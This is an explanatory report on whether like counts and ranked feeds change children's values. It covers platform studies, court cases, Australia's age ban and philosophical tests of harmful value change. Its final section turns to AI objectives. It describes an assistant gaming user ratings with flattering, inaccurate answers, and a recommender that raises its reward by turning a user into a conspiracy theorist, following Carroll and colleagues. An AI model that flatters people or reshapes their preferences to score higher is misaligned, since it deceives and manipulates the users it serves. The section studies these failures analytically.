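| --- | --- | --- |
| After seven minutes of many likes | +0.70 | +3.89 |
| After seven minutes of few likes | −5.96 | −2.71 |
| Over the whole experiment | −5.26 | +1.19 |

The younger group's mood fell about twice as far when the likes decreased. Chance could produce a difference this large about one time in 28, so the result needs repeating. Everyone got many likes first and fewer later, and no comparison group kept getting many throughout, so the younger participants may just have got bored of posting other people's memes sooner. The age groups also didn't differ in how the drop in likes affected their pace of posting, although the Instagram data had suggested they would.

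Finally, the researchers scanned the brains of 96 people aged 18 to 24 who had shared their Instagram histories. On average, these went back nearly six years, to a first post at age 14. The researchers used software to search for brain regions whose size helped to predict a person's learning rate, and found several that are involved in processing rewards and emotions. The size of one of them, the amygdala, also helped to predict social anxiety and problematic social media use.

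This last study is the weakest of the three. The team scanned each person once, so a difference in the brain could be a cause of sensitivity to likes, a result of years of likes, or neither. The learning rates themselves are also shaky. When the researchers tried their method on simulated users, it detected a difference between two groups, but an individual's estimated learning rate had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one. That is good enough for comparing thousands of teenagers with thousands of adults, but not for explaining why one person differs from another. (The scanned participants had posted more than the simulated users, which may have helped.)

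Turner and colleagues also found that younger Twitter users adjusted their posting more in response to likes, so the age difference is probably real, if small. It shows that likes influence teenagers' behaviour slightly more than older users'. It doesn't show whether teenagers come to want likes more as they get older, but six years of one person's posts could help to answer that. If likes had gained influence over these users, their average learning rate should have been higher at 19 than at 14, although growing up would be expected to lower it.

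### Fame on children's television

In *The Rise of Fame* (2011), Yalda Uhls and Patricia Greenfield, psychologists at UCLA, studied the values in American television shows popular with children aged about 9 to 11. They had 60 adults rate how important 16 values were in two shows from each of 1967, 1977, 1987, 1997 and 2007. Fame rose from 15th in 1997 to first in 2007, while community feeling fell from first to 11th.

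The two shows for 2007 were *American Idol*, a singing contest, and *Hannah Montana*, a comedy about a schoolgirl who is secretly a pop star. Both are about fame, so it is unsurprising that fame ranked first. With only two shows for each year, a different pair could have produced a very different ranking, although it is still relevant that children were watching these two.

Uhls and Greenfield then held focus groups with 20 children aged 10 to 12, who chose fame more often than any other goal for their own future (*The Value of Fame*, 2012). They suggested that two influences were reinforcing each other: shows about becoming famous, and websites where a child could post a video and find an audience. Twenty children are far too few to represent a generation, and talking about pop stars in a group of friends may make children more likely to wish for fame.

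In 2014 Uhls, Zgourou and Greenfield published a larger survey, of 315 Americans aged 9 to 15. Children who spent more time watching television and using social networking sites tended to have more individualistic goals, such as being famous. This is probably the most direct evidence that children's social media use is correlated with their values.

The link is still only a correlation. A girl who already dreams of being a singer has a good reason to open an account and post videos of herself singing. Television also showed the same link as social networking, although it doesn't display like counts or rank programmes by a child's replies. A common influence, such as how celebrities behaved on both, would explain the survey as well as metrics would.

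The timing is a bigger problem for the argument that metrics are to blame. Fame had become the top value in children's television by 2007, before Facebook had a like button, Instagram existed or engagement-ranked feeds were common. In a follow-up published in 2021, Uhls and colleagues at UCLA found that fame had dropped to sixth place in popular shows from 2017, with achievement first, even though ranked feeds and follower counts were widespread by then.

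That objection isn't decisive, because what television shows emphasise is at best a rough guide to what children value, and children had other things to watch by 2017. A child who wanted to see people become famous could go to YouTube, so the emphasis on fame may have moved there from television. But anyone who cites the rise as evidence of what social media does to children must also explain the fall, and the rise looks more like a product of talent shows.

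### Do children want to be influencers?

Surveys about children's dream jobs get more attention than any of this research, and companies with something to sell pay for many of them. In 2019, to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the Moon landing, the toy company Lego commissioned the Harris Poll to ask 3,000 children aged 8 to 12 which of five jobs they wanted. In the US and Britain, about 30% wanted to be YouTubers and 11% wanted to be astronauts. In China, the figures were 18% and 56%. Chinese children also had plenty of short videos to watch, so the gap suggests that what people in a country admire matters at least as much as the metrics its apps use.

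Morning Consult, which sells market research to brands, reported in 2023 that 57% of Americans aged 13 to 26 said they would become influencers if they had the chance. Among American adults of all ages, 41% said the same. Young people were keener, but so many adults gave the same answer that the survey is weak evidence of a transformation in children's values.

The wording of these questions matters a lot. People asked "Would you, if you could?" can imagine having fame and money without giving anything up. *Dream Jobs?*, a 2020 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used an open question from 2018 that asked 15-year-olds what job they expected to have at 30. The most common answers included doctor and teacher, and influencer wasn't in the top ten for girls or boys. The teenagers may have given sensible answers because they were in school.

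Even a well-designed survey of this kind would measure only which jobs children want. One girl may want to be an influencer because she wants strangers to admire her, and another because she loves make-up and sees that people make a living from it. Only the first mainly wants fame. To find out whether children's values change, researchers would have to ask them why they want the job, and ask the same children again as they get older.

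### What Meta wanted from young users

US court cases have made public some of what Meta's staff wrote about children. These documents show whether the company aimed to increase the time that young people in particular spent on its platforms or only had a target for all users, but they can't show what happened to anyone's values.

For some years, Meta had targets for young users. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* describes a 2016 email that gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent". The campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026) lists as an exhibit another set of emails from that year, in which an employee wrote that Mark Zuckerberg had made teenagers the company's top priority for the first half of 2017.

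Some documents concerned children below Instagram's minimum age of 13. Duffy, Delouya and Miracle report in *Takeaways*, a CNN account of Zuckerberg's testimony, that a 2015 document estimated that Instagram had more than four million users under 13, including 30% of all Americans aged 10 to 12. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) mentions internal goals for increasing the time that 10-year-olds spent on the app. Zuckerberg told the court that he couldn't remember the context of an email from more than ten years ago.

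An internal Meta study of long-term retention in children aged roughly 10 to 12 suggests why a company would want such young users. A lawyer for the states told the court that Meta had found it was better for the company if children started younger. Zuckerberg pointed out that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Instagram's revenue. That answers the charge that Meta wanted immediate revenue from them, but it could still have wanted to keep them as customers for decades.

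The evidence for more recent targets is weaker. Zuckerberg testified that he had stopped giving teams specific goals for time spent, and according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*, most of the documents that focus on time date from 2017 or 2018. But in a 2022 performance review, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, described a goal of keeping the app culturally relevant "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens". Another 2022 document included a forecast that average use across all ages would grow from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg said this was a milestone the company expected to reach, not a goal, though the distinction may have made little difference to any engineer whose work was judged against it.

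All of these quotations are public because lawyers suing Meta chose them, often taking single sentences from long exchanges. Less has come out about other companies' targets. According to an internal TikTok report quoted by RNZ (2025), minors lack the mental control to limit their own screen time. If the quotation is fair, TikTok knew about the problem, but this doesn't show that it set a target to exploit it.

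### Where the cases stand

A 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley sued Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles, saying that their platforms had hooked her as a child and caused anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia. Meta blamed her difficult childhood. In March 2026 a jury found both companies liable. The judge later refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

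A second Los Angeles trial ended without a verdict. Meta settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap, Snapchat's owner, settled later, on 2 November. A separate case in New Mexico ended with $942 million in damages against Meta.

The largest case was in Oakland, where four states went to trial against Meta on 18 August 2026 on behalf of a coalition of 29. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories for up to $17 billion. The judge approved the deal the day it was announced, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, as Jackson (2026) notes in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*. The settlement does not cover the claims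 of the many families and school districts that have also sued.

These cases are about mental health, compulsive use, privacy and whether companies misled the public. None of them required a court to decide whether a platform had changed what a child cares about, so the verdicts shouldn't be read as findings that one had. A child can become depressed without any change in values. Children can also come to care more about followers than friends while remaining cheerful, and they would then have no injury to sue over.

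In an internal Meta survey from 2021, 21% of users aged 13 to 15 reported a negative social comparison on Instagram within a single week. This bears more directly on values than the other evidence does, because feeling bad that somebody else is prettier or more popular requires caring about being pretty or popular. But most 14-year-olds cared about both long before Instagram, so the figure shows that the app triggers an existing insecurity, not that it created one.

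### A ban on showing likes to teenagers

We may learn more about values from the settlement than we would have from the court trial. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta can no longer show numbers of likes or reactions to users under 18. The summary makes no exception for a user's own posts, as Instagram's earlier test of hidden counts did. Meta must also offer under-18s a feed that isn't personalised.

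A very large number of teenagers will lose a visible score and get it back when they turn 18. Researchers could ask people just below and just above that age what they value. But under-18s will also have a default limit of two hours a day, a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m. and no notifications during school hours. If the values of 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds started to diverge, any of these differences could be responsible, as could leaving home.

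Studying families that lift the other restrictions would partly solve this problem. Parents can lift the time limit and the night-time block, but the attorney general's summary mentions no such option for the like counts. In these families, the missing like counts would be one of the few differences left. The families may be unusual, and the comparison would miss effects that take years to appear, but it would still provide better evidence than any now available on whether visible scores affect teenagers' values.

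The non-personalised feed will be less useful for research because teenagers choose it for themselves, and those who do were presumably already uneasy about the usual feed.

The rules may also spread to other platforms. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that Meta will release about $5.3 billion of the settlement only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety features and pay the same amount between them. If those two companies delay, researchers will be able to study the same teenagers while one app hides all likes and another shows them.

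### Australia's age limit

Australia has gone further and tried to keep children off the platforms altogether. Since 10 December 2025, services including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, YouTube and X have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to A$49.5 million, and in June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum.

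Two evaluations of Australia's social media ban for under-16s have published early results. One, by the online safety regulator, eSafety, is a two-year study that surveyed more than 4,000 people, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March. The share who used a platform at all, with or without an account, fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most of those who had accounts before the ban either still had them or had opened new ones.

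Researchers led by the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 people aged 12 to 17 from before the country's social media ban for under-16s until three months after it. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Between 15% and 19% of the young people had used a fake account, and on some platforms as many as 29% had used somebody else's. Daily use stayed level among those aged 12 and 13, fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. Since teenagers tend to use social media more as they get older, the fall at 14 and 15 may understate the ban's effect.

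The published results mostly describe accounts, use and ways round the rules. Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that eSafety also checked whether children had turned to AI chatbots instead, and found no statistically significant change. These results are only a first step towards answering the question of values, because a ban can't show what social media does to children until it takes many of them off it.

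The share of Australian children with an account has fallen by about ten percentage points. Even if losing an account shifted a child's values by half a standard deviation, about four times the effect that switching on X's algorithm had on adults' opinions, the average for all Australian children would move by only about 0.05 standard deviations. The ban also started across the country on the same day, so researchers have no Australian children of the same age outside it to compare with. They could use children abroad, but Britain, France, Spain and several other countries are working on similar laws, so researchers would need to collect baseline data there soon.

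The two falls in eSafety's figures also mean different things. A child who loses her account but keeps watching YouTube without one still sees recommended videos, though the site has less information about her to base them on. She does lose her followers and the likes on her own videos. So far, then, Australia has done more to remove these personal scores than to remove children's feeds, so any early change in children's values would be a clue about the effect of the scores.

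## What separates a harmful change of values from a welcome one?

A study could meet every condition and show that like counts had changed what a group of children cared about without showing that the change was harmful. Parents expect children's values to change, and most would worry about a 16-year-old who cared about exactly the same things as when she was 8. Anyone who objects to what platforms do therefore needs a way to tell a harmful change from a welcome one. Philosophers and economists have proposed several tests, but none works in every case.

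### Everyone's values come from somewhere

Markets, workplaces and schools help to form people's wants. The economist Samuel Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, complained that most of his colleagues took those wants as given. He compared this to Thomas Hobbes asking readers to imagine people who had sprung out of the earth fully grown, like mushrooms.

Bowles collected a good deal of evidence for this. One research team classified 79 mostly non-literate societies by how they got their food, and found that this alone was a good guide to whether they raised children to be obedient or assertive. In an experiment, less than four hours of working on set tasks changed people's attitudes to family and society, although nobody had mentioned either subject. Two American studies from the 1970s found that a high school gave better grades to pupils with the traits that supervisors elsewhere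 valued in employees, such as being dependable and punctual. (The supervisors gave low ratings to workers whose colleagues called them creative or independent.)

Bowles admits that little of this would convince a determined sceptic. But if even half of it is right, a girl who never opens an app still gets many of her values from institutions that have their own uses for her. The objection to platforms can't be just that they influence people's values, because nobody escapes such influence. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* doesn't require autonomous people to be the original source of their values, but it does require them to be able to assess those values critically.

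Bowles argues that how people acquire their preferences is a matter of public concern, because those preferences affect others. People benefit from having generous neighbours but not from having neighbours with a taste for violence, so he doesn't conclude that every influence is acceptable.

### Two ways to change a girl who draws

Ines, a hypothetical teenager, takes up drawing at 13 because she enjoys it. She sketches passengers on the bus. Then she starts posting her drawings, and two years later she mostly draws celebrities because those drawings get the most views. An evening spent on a drawing that nobody views feels wasted to her, and she now judges her friends' hobbies by the size of their audience too. In this example, the change in her values is real and lasting, and the view count caused it, though that would be hard to establish in practice.

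In another version of the story, she never posts anything, and an art teacher changes her instead. At 15 she spends her evenings drawing the bones of the hand. She cares about getting things right, in her other subjects too, and finds her old bus sketches sloppy.

Most people would regret the first change and welcome the second. A good test should explain why, or give a reason to think they're mistaken.

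### Would she have approved at 13?

At 13, Ines might well have been appalled to learn that she would end up drawing pop stars for strangers, but she is unlikely to have been any keener on the bones of the hand. If a change of values were harmful whenever the earlier self would not have approved of it, both changes would be harmful.

But at 13, Ines doesn't know what either life is like. L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it and changes their core preferences or goals. Her standard example is having a first child. In another, Dracula invites you to become a vampire, and Paul (2019) points out that you can't know what being one will be like, however much you find out beforehand. Ines has never had ten thousand viewers or got a difficult hand exactly right, so she is poorly placed to judge a life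 built around either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* surveys the replies to Paul. One is that people can learn a lot from similar experiences and from those who have gone before them. Another is that you can sensibly decide to look inside a mystery box without knowing what you will see, if everyone who looks has a good experience but can't describe it. Ines could likewise have asked older teenagers whether they were glad they had started posting. Their answers would help only if she was like them in the ways that matter, and she might have no way of knowing whether she was.

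There was also no moment when anyone could have asked Ines to approve the change in her values. *Expanding transformative experience* (2019) argues that many transformations build up gradually. Ines decided to post one drawing and then another, without ever choosing between her old values and her new ones. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended approaching life's biggest decisions in small, reversible steps, such as moving in together before getting married. Posting already works like that, and Ines's values changed through those small steps.

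Still, an earlier self sometimes has good reason to object to a change. Derek Parfit, another philosopher, imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears what it will do to him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. His objection carries weight because he has foreseen a particular kind of corruption and knows what is likely to cause it. If Ines had written in her diary at 13 that she never wanted to become someone who draws for views, that would count against the change. But it would be absurd to let earlier selves veto every change they objected to, because children could then forbid themselves to grow up.

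### Does she approve at 15?

By 15 Ines has had the experience. Suppose she says she is glad of it. She has an audience, and her faces have improved. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein rely on this kind of judgement to defend "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options. They say a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

But Ines may approve only because her values have adapted to her situation. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. The fox would say he loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, but he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. Elster asks why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if their limited options have shaped those wants.

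Something similar could have happened to Ines. If the platform's ranking showed her bus sketches to almost nobody, she may have spared herself the disappointment of having no audience by deciding that they were dull. We then couldn't take her contentment at 15 as evidence that she had lost nothing.

Approval doesn't distinguish the two versions of Ines either, since the one who draws bones is just as glad. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a harder case. Parents of a deaf child may have to decide on a cochlear implant before the child is three. A child who grows up in a deaf community and one who grows up among hearing people may each be glad of the life they have, and neither can properly imagine the other's. Their gladness therefore can't show which decision was better.

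Regret is better evidence than approval. An influence strong enough to change people's values will often make them approve of the change too, so anyone who regrets it does so despite that influence. If Ines said at 15 that she wished she had never seen a view count, we should give that more weight than if she said she was happy.

Richard Pettigrew has proposed combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves, giving each self a weight. If every year of life counted equally and a platform permanently changed Ines's values at 15, the roughly sixty or seventy years she lived afterwards would outweigh the years before. Earlier and more lasting changes would therefore be easier to justify, though it seems they should be harder. Pettigrew's method allows other weights, but choosing them brings back the question of which self to trust. Paul objects that the method treats a person's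 future selves like other people.

### Does she want to want views?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. An addict may crave a drug but wish the craving would go away. That wish is a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. According to Pomona College's notes on Frankfurt, the unwilling addict lacks free will because the desire he acts on isn't the one he wants to act on.

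On this test, the change in Ines is harmful if she catches herself checking the view count and wishes she didn't care, but acceptable if she cares about views and is content to. The test has a clear advantage over asking whether she is happy, because many people enjoy things they would rather not want.

James Williams (2018), in *Stand Out of Our Light*, uses Frankfurt's idea to argue that technology designed to hold people's attention threatens more than their concentration. Williams, a Google strategist who became a philosopher, describes three kinds of attention as lights:

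- The spotlight lets people do what they want to do. Ines loses it when a notification interrupts her drawing.
- The starlight lets them be who they want to be. She loses it when she spends her evenings on portraits that she doesn't think are worth making.
- The daylight consists of abilities such as reflection, memory and reasoning, which people need in order to "want what we want to want". If she loses it, she no longer stops to ask whether the portraits are worth making.

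Williams had an experience much like hers. He spent more and more time thinking up clever posts, having come to value likes "for their own sake", and forgot why he had wanted to communicate with all those people. He counts this as a loss of starlight, since he could still see that he was living by the wrong values. Losing the daylight would be worse, because someone who can't reflect can't notice the problem. Frankfurt's test would also fail, because if Ines never had a quiet half-hour to think, she would report no conflict between her desires.

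The evidence for this last stage is thin. Williams cites research showing that people take 23 minutes on average to regain their focus after an interruption, but that is about concentration, not about forming values. He also links a falling commitment to democracy in many countries to the digital media they share, though much else changed in those countries at the same time. He presents the three lights as a way of thinking about the problem and says he isn't making a scientific claim. His own story cuts both ways too. He noticed what was happening to him and wrote a book about it, so his daylight evidently survived. (Then again, people who had lost theirs wouldn't be writing such books.)

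A deeper problem with Frankfurt's test is that outside influences shape second-order desires too. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to be obedient. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have such disobedient desires. Frankfurt's test seems to favour her wish to be obedient, even though her reluctance to do the dishes looks healthier. Similarly, after two years of videos about how serious artists build a following, Ines might feel ashamed that she still enjoys sketching on the bus, and the test would then count against that enjoyment.

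Agnes Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, identifies a different gap. People can approve or disapprove of a desire only by the values they already have. Someone may conclude that her other commitments ought to make her care about politics and still not care. So this kind of approval can't explain how anyone acquires a new value, including the one Ines gets from her teacher.

### Who would she have been otherwise?

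Another approach is to compare Ines with the person she would have become without the platform. Carroll and colleagues use a version of this comparison in their "safe shifts", which take a simulated user's undisturbed preferences as the baseline. For a real girl, someone has to choose the baseline, and no choice is neutral because something would shape her in every case. Without the app, she might have gone on sketching on the bus, given up drawing at 14, or joined an art class and started drawing for grades. If she had used the same app with the view counts hidden, she might have drawn whatever her friends praised.

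Ines could not have stayed out of it, either. Bowles describes a study of African tribes in which herders valued independence more than farmers did. But farmers in mainly herding tribes valued it almost twice as much as farmers in mainly farming tribes. The farmers' values seem to have depended on their neighbours' work as well as their own. If Ines had never posted, she would still have gone to school with classmates who did, and might have picked up their interest in view counts.

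Even a perfect comparison would show only how much the platform had changed her. The teacher changed her too, perhaps more. People also drift into bad values without anyone pushing them, so an influence that changes how their values would have developed may do them good. The comparison matters for deciding who is responsible for a change, but we need some other standard to judge whether the change was harmful.

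### How did the change come about?

The remaining way to tell them apart is by the process that changed Ines's values. In a good process, she would know what was influencing her, be given reasons she could assess, and be free to stop.

Colburn's account of awareness is the most precise. He defines autonomy as deciding for yourself what is valuable and living by that decision. On his account, an influence undermines autonomy when it is covert, meaning that it would no longer explain the person's preference if they knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single-frame pictures of ice cream during a film. Viewers want ice cream afterwards and think this is because ice cream is nice. Once they learn about the pictures, they must either find their own reason for wanting it or treat the desire as an unwelcome craving.

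The fox fits this definition, because he can't sincerely believe that the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because he can't reach them. But if Ines knows that few people will ever pay for bus sketches and sets out to enjoy portraits so that she can earn a living, her change doesn't fit, because it is deliberate. Elster calls this character planning and has no objection to it.

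A parent could try the test on Ines by saying, "You used to love sketching on the bus, and you stopped because the number under those drawings was small." If she then stops believing the sketches were dull, the influence was covert. If she replies that she already knows this and likes having an audience, the influence wasn't covert.

Visible scores will often pass this test, because the view count is on the screen and many users know it is there to keep them posting. They may still care about it, much as Disney's workers couldn't ignore the leaderboard they hated. Colburn treats freedom from covert influence as necessary for deciding independently but leaves open whether it is enough, and for metrics it probably isn't.

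The two versions of Ines differ more clearly in the reasons available to them. Her teacher can tell her that the thumb joins the hand in the wrong place, and she can check this against her own hand. A view count shows her how many people watched, but not whether the drawing was good. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) mention a view of manipulation that fits this difference. On this view, an attempt to change behaviour is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. They also argue that people have preferences about how their preferences change. Ines might be happy to end up loving portraits and still mind that a view count led her to love them.

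Yet insisting on good reasons from the start would be far too strict. Bowles thinks people acquire most preferences as they acquire an accent, without choosing them for a purpose. Callard adds that people often have to start pursuing a value before they can understand it. Her example is a student who wants to love classical music but can't yet hear what is good about it. For now she listens to get a good grade. This embarrasses her a little, and she hopes to become someone who would listen without a grade. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, because they motivate her now but point towards a better reason that only her later self will fully grasp. Ines, too, may have drawn her first hand just to please the teacher.

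View counts could play the same part. A shy girl might post for views while hoping to become an artist who doesn't need them. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard distinguishes this kind of aspiration, in which people try to learn a new value, from ambition, in which they pursue something whose worth they believe they already understand. Either can turn into the other, and what went wrong for Ines may be that her aspiration turned into an ambition. At 13 she was finding out what drawing could mean to her, but by 15 she was pursuing more of something she already knew she wanted.

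Callard says, however, that nobody can aspire to a bad value, because aspiring is a kind of learning and people can't learn what isn't true. So we would have to decide whether a large audience is worth wanting before we could say whether Ines was aspiring when she came to want one. A parent who thinks fame is empty and one who thinks it is a fine goal will disagree about her, and describing how her values changed won't settle their disagreement.

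Freedom to leave is also a hard test to apply. Ines can delete the app, but she would lose her followers and might lose touch with some friends. Thaler calls obstacles that serve the designer at the user's expense "sludge", which includes making it needlessly slow or complicated for users to do what is good for them. Users' freedom is also limited if, as Nguyen complains, they can't adjust a metric to suit themselves. But children can't leave school, and few people think this makes everything they learn there harmful.

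This is still the most useful of the five tests because it can identify a problem while the change is happening, and because people who disagree about fame can agree that a girl should know what is influencing her and be able to stop. It works best alongside a person's later regrets, which may reveal harm that nobody noticed at the time.

### Profit, scale and personalisation

The art teacher and the platform differ in other ways that these tests miss. The platform makes money when Ines keeps posting, whether or not it is good for her. A commercial stake doesn't make an influence harmful, since piano teachers charge for lessons, but it does remove a reason for trust. A decent piano teacher will sometimes tell a miserable pupil to give up, even though it means losing the fees. A ranking system that maximises engagement would do the same only if somebody had built that into its objective. Without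 that trust, Ines has more need for the safeguards of a good process, including an easy way to leave.

The number of people affected also matters. A teacher with odd tastes influences perhaps thirty pupils a year, and a teacher in the next town has different tastes. A platform can push millions of young artists towards the same celebrities. Each artist might be no worse off than a pupil of the odd teacher, but together they would produce a narrower range of art, and it would be harder to find someone unaffected who could point this out.

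Universal schooling is a partial precedent for influence on this scale. According to Bowles, it moved much of children's upbringing from their families to a central system and made what they learned more uniform. Societies mostly accepted this, but they also treated schooling as public business. Bowles thinks the same reasoning applies to economic institutions that shape preferences. If it does, a platform's effect on children's values is public business too, even when every user has agreed to the terms.

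Adapting to each person is the hardest difference to judge, because good teachers do it too. Ines can tell her teacher that she wants to get better at drawing hands, but a system trained on her behaviour would learn only which drawings she lingers over and which numbers bring her back. Its influence is also harder for other people to check. Parents can read a school's reading list or watch the advert that everyone else saw, but nobody else sees quite the same feed as Ines, so no classmate could tell from their own feed if hers had been steering her towards celebrities.

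Companies could use the same abilities to help users. In an experiment published in 2014, Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts that about 700,000 people saw for a week, and found very small changes in the emotional tone of what they wrote. The public was outraged at the manipulation. Williams thinks the experiment showed that Facebook could measure how a design affects users' emotions, and that people missed an opportunity to demand that it use this ability for their benefit. Nobody has shown that a company can measure how a design affects users' values, and a company that could do so would also know how to change them.

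The law has mostly dealt with injuries. A 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act, quoted by Franklin and colleagues, would have banned subliminal techniques that distort behaviour, but only if they caused physical or psychological harm. If Ines had been cheerful and healthy after her two years, the ban wouldn't have covered her case.

### Children too young to ask

Ines can answer questions about what she wants, but a six-year-old watching videos on her father's tablet can't say much about who she hopes to become, so we can't judge a change in her values by whether she approved of it beforehand. Frankfurt's test doesn't help either. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* explains that he counted children, like animals, as "wantons", who have desires but don't care which of them they act on. That is surely wrong about most 15-year-olds, but it may be close to the truth about six-year-olds.

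Parents usually decide for their children, as they do about cochlear implants. Before an operation, they can find out what it involves and meet people who have had it. Parents who agree to an app's terms can't find out what the feed will show their daughter a year from now, because that depends on what she watches until then. Their consent carries some weight, but it doesn't justify every change that follows.

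It might be better to ask instead whether an influence helps the child become someone who can judge it. Callard says that parents and teachers can help people acquire values but can't do the work for them. A father who asks his daughter why she liked a video gives her practice in assessing her own tastes. Williams's argument is also strongest for children. An adult who stops reflecting loses an ability that a child who never starts may not develop at all. Without it, she could neither approve nor disapprove of what had happened to her.

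Adults can also avoid closing off a child's options. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Jennifer Lackey's argument against life sentences without parole, which is that people change, often profoundly, and such a sentence prevents a court from ever taking that change into account. By similar reasoning, adults who shape a child before she can object should leave her able to revise the result. They can't do this completely, because a child brought up with or without a religion will never know what the other childhood would have been like.

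Finally, the people responsible should be able to give the child an honest explanation when she is older. The art teacher could say, "I made you draw hands because I thought you would come to love it." A platform might have to say that it showed her a number because children who saw one posted more often. As an adult, she could reasonably accept the first explanation and resent the second. But she might accept the second because her values had adapted, like the fox's, so this test can't be the only safeguard.

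Visible scores are one of the easier cases, because children can wait to see them. Meta's settlement with the states requires it to hide like counts from users until they turn 18. Some shy 14-year-olds will miss encouragement that would have helped them. But people who first see the counts at 18 can still decide to care about them, while someone who has drawn for views since she was eight can't find out what she would have drawn otherwise.

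## What does this imply for the objectives given to AI systems?

A company can hide a like count, but its recommender system still needs something to maximise. So do AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which companies train partly on people's approval of their answers. Most designers would like their software to give people what they really want, but nobody knows how to write that as a formula, so they choose a substitute that software can measure.

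### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a central bank relies on them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The harder a system pursues a stand-in, the worse the problem tends to get. Suppose users rate an assistant's answers, and each rating is the sum of points for accuracy and points for charm. A hasty answer gets 5 for accuracy and 2 for charm, a total of 7, and a careful one gets 8 and 2, a total of 10. A system that picks the higher-rated of these two will also pick the more accurate one, so ratings look like a sensible target. A more powerful system searches more widely and finds a third answer, full of compliments and mistakes, that gets 3 for accuracy and 9 for charm.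 That answer's rating of 12 is the highest, so the system chooses it even though it is the least accurate of the three.

People can usually still see that something has gone wrong. When ranking by clicks led to misleading thumbnails on YouTube, viewers still wanted what the thumbnails had led them to expect, and the company changed its target. But if the thumbnails had also changed viewers' tastes, so that they came to enjoy whatever videos they got, the company would have seen good results in both clicks and surveys. Franklin and colleagues argue that trying to make AI satisfy human preferences is futile unless designers recognise that AI can change those preferences.

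### A system that can change its judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) put this problem into mathematical form in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Three of them had also worked on the earlier method for penalising induced preference shifts. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts over time. At each step, the system picks an action, the world changes, and the system receives a reward. Its goal is to maximise the total reward.

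The standard model has one fixed rule for rewards. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on the person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers anything that affects how the person judges the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ. In simplified form, the total becomes

total reward = sum over t of R(sₜ, aₜ; θ)

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t and aₜ is the system's action. The formula leaves open which θ to use, because the person may be in a different cognitive state at each step.

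Carroll and colleagues' main example is a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which lets him go back to normal. Carroll and colleagues chose the rewards below.

| | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judged by Bob as he normally is | 10 | −100 |
| Judged by Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

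Over ten steps, the totals depend entirely on which Bob does the judging.

| | Always leave him alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judged by Bob as he normally is | 100 | −1,000 |
| Judged by Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Judged by Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |

The last row describes recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Such a system would convert Bob if it planned at least three steps ahead. He would hate the first conspiracy theory (−100) but like the next two (100 each), for a total of 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone.

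Making the conversion more unpleasant only means that a system must plan further ahead for it to be worthwhile. If the first step carried a penalty of 10,000 instead of 100, a system that planned 113 or more steps ahead would still do better by converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for changes that can't be reversed. If the changed person gives a higher average reward than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to make the change.

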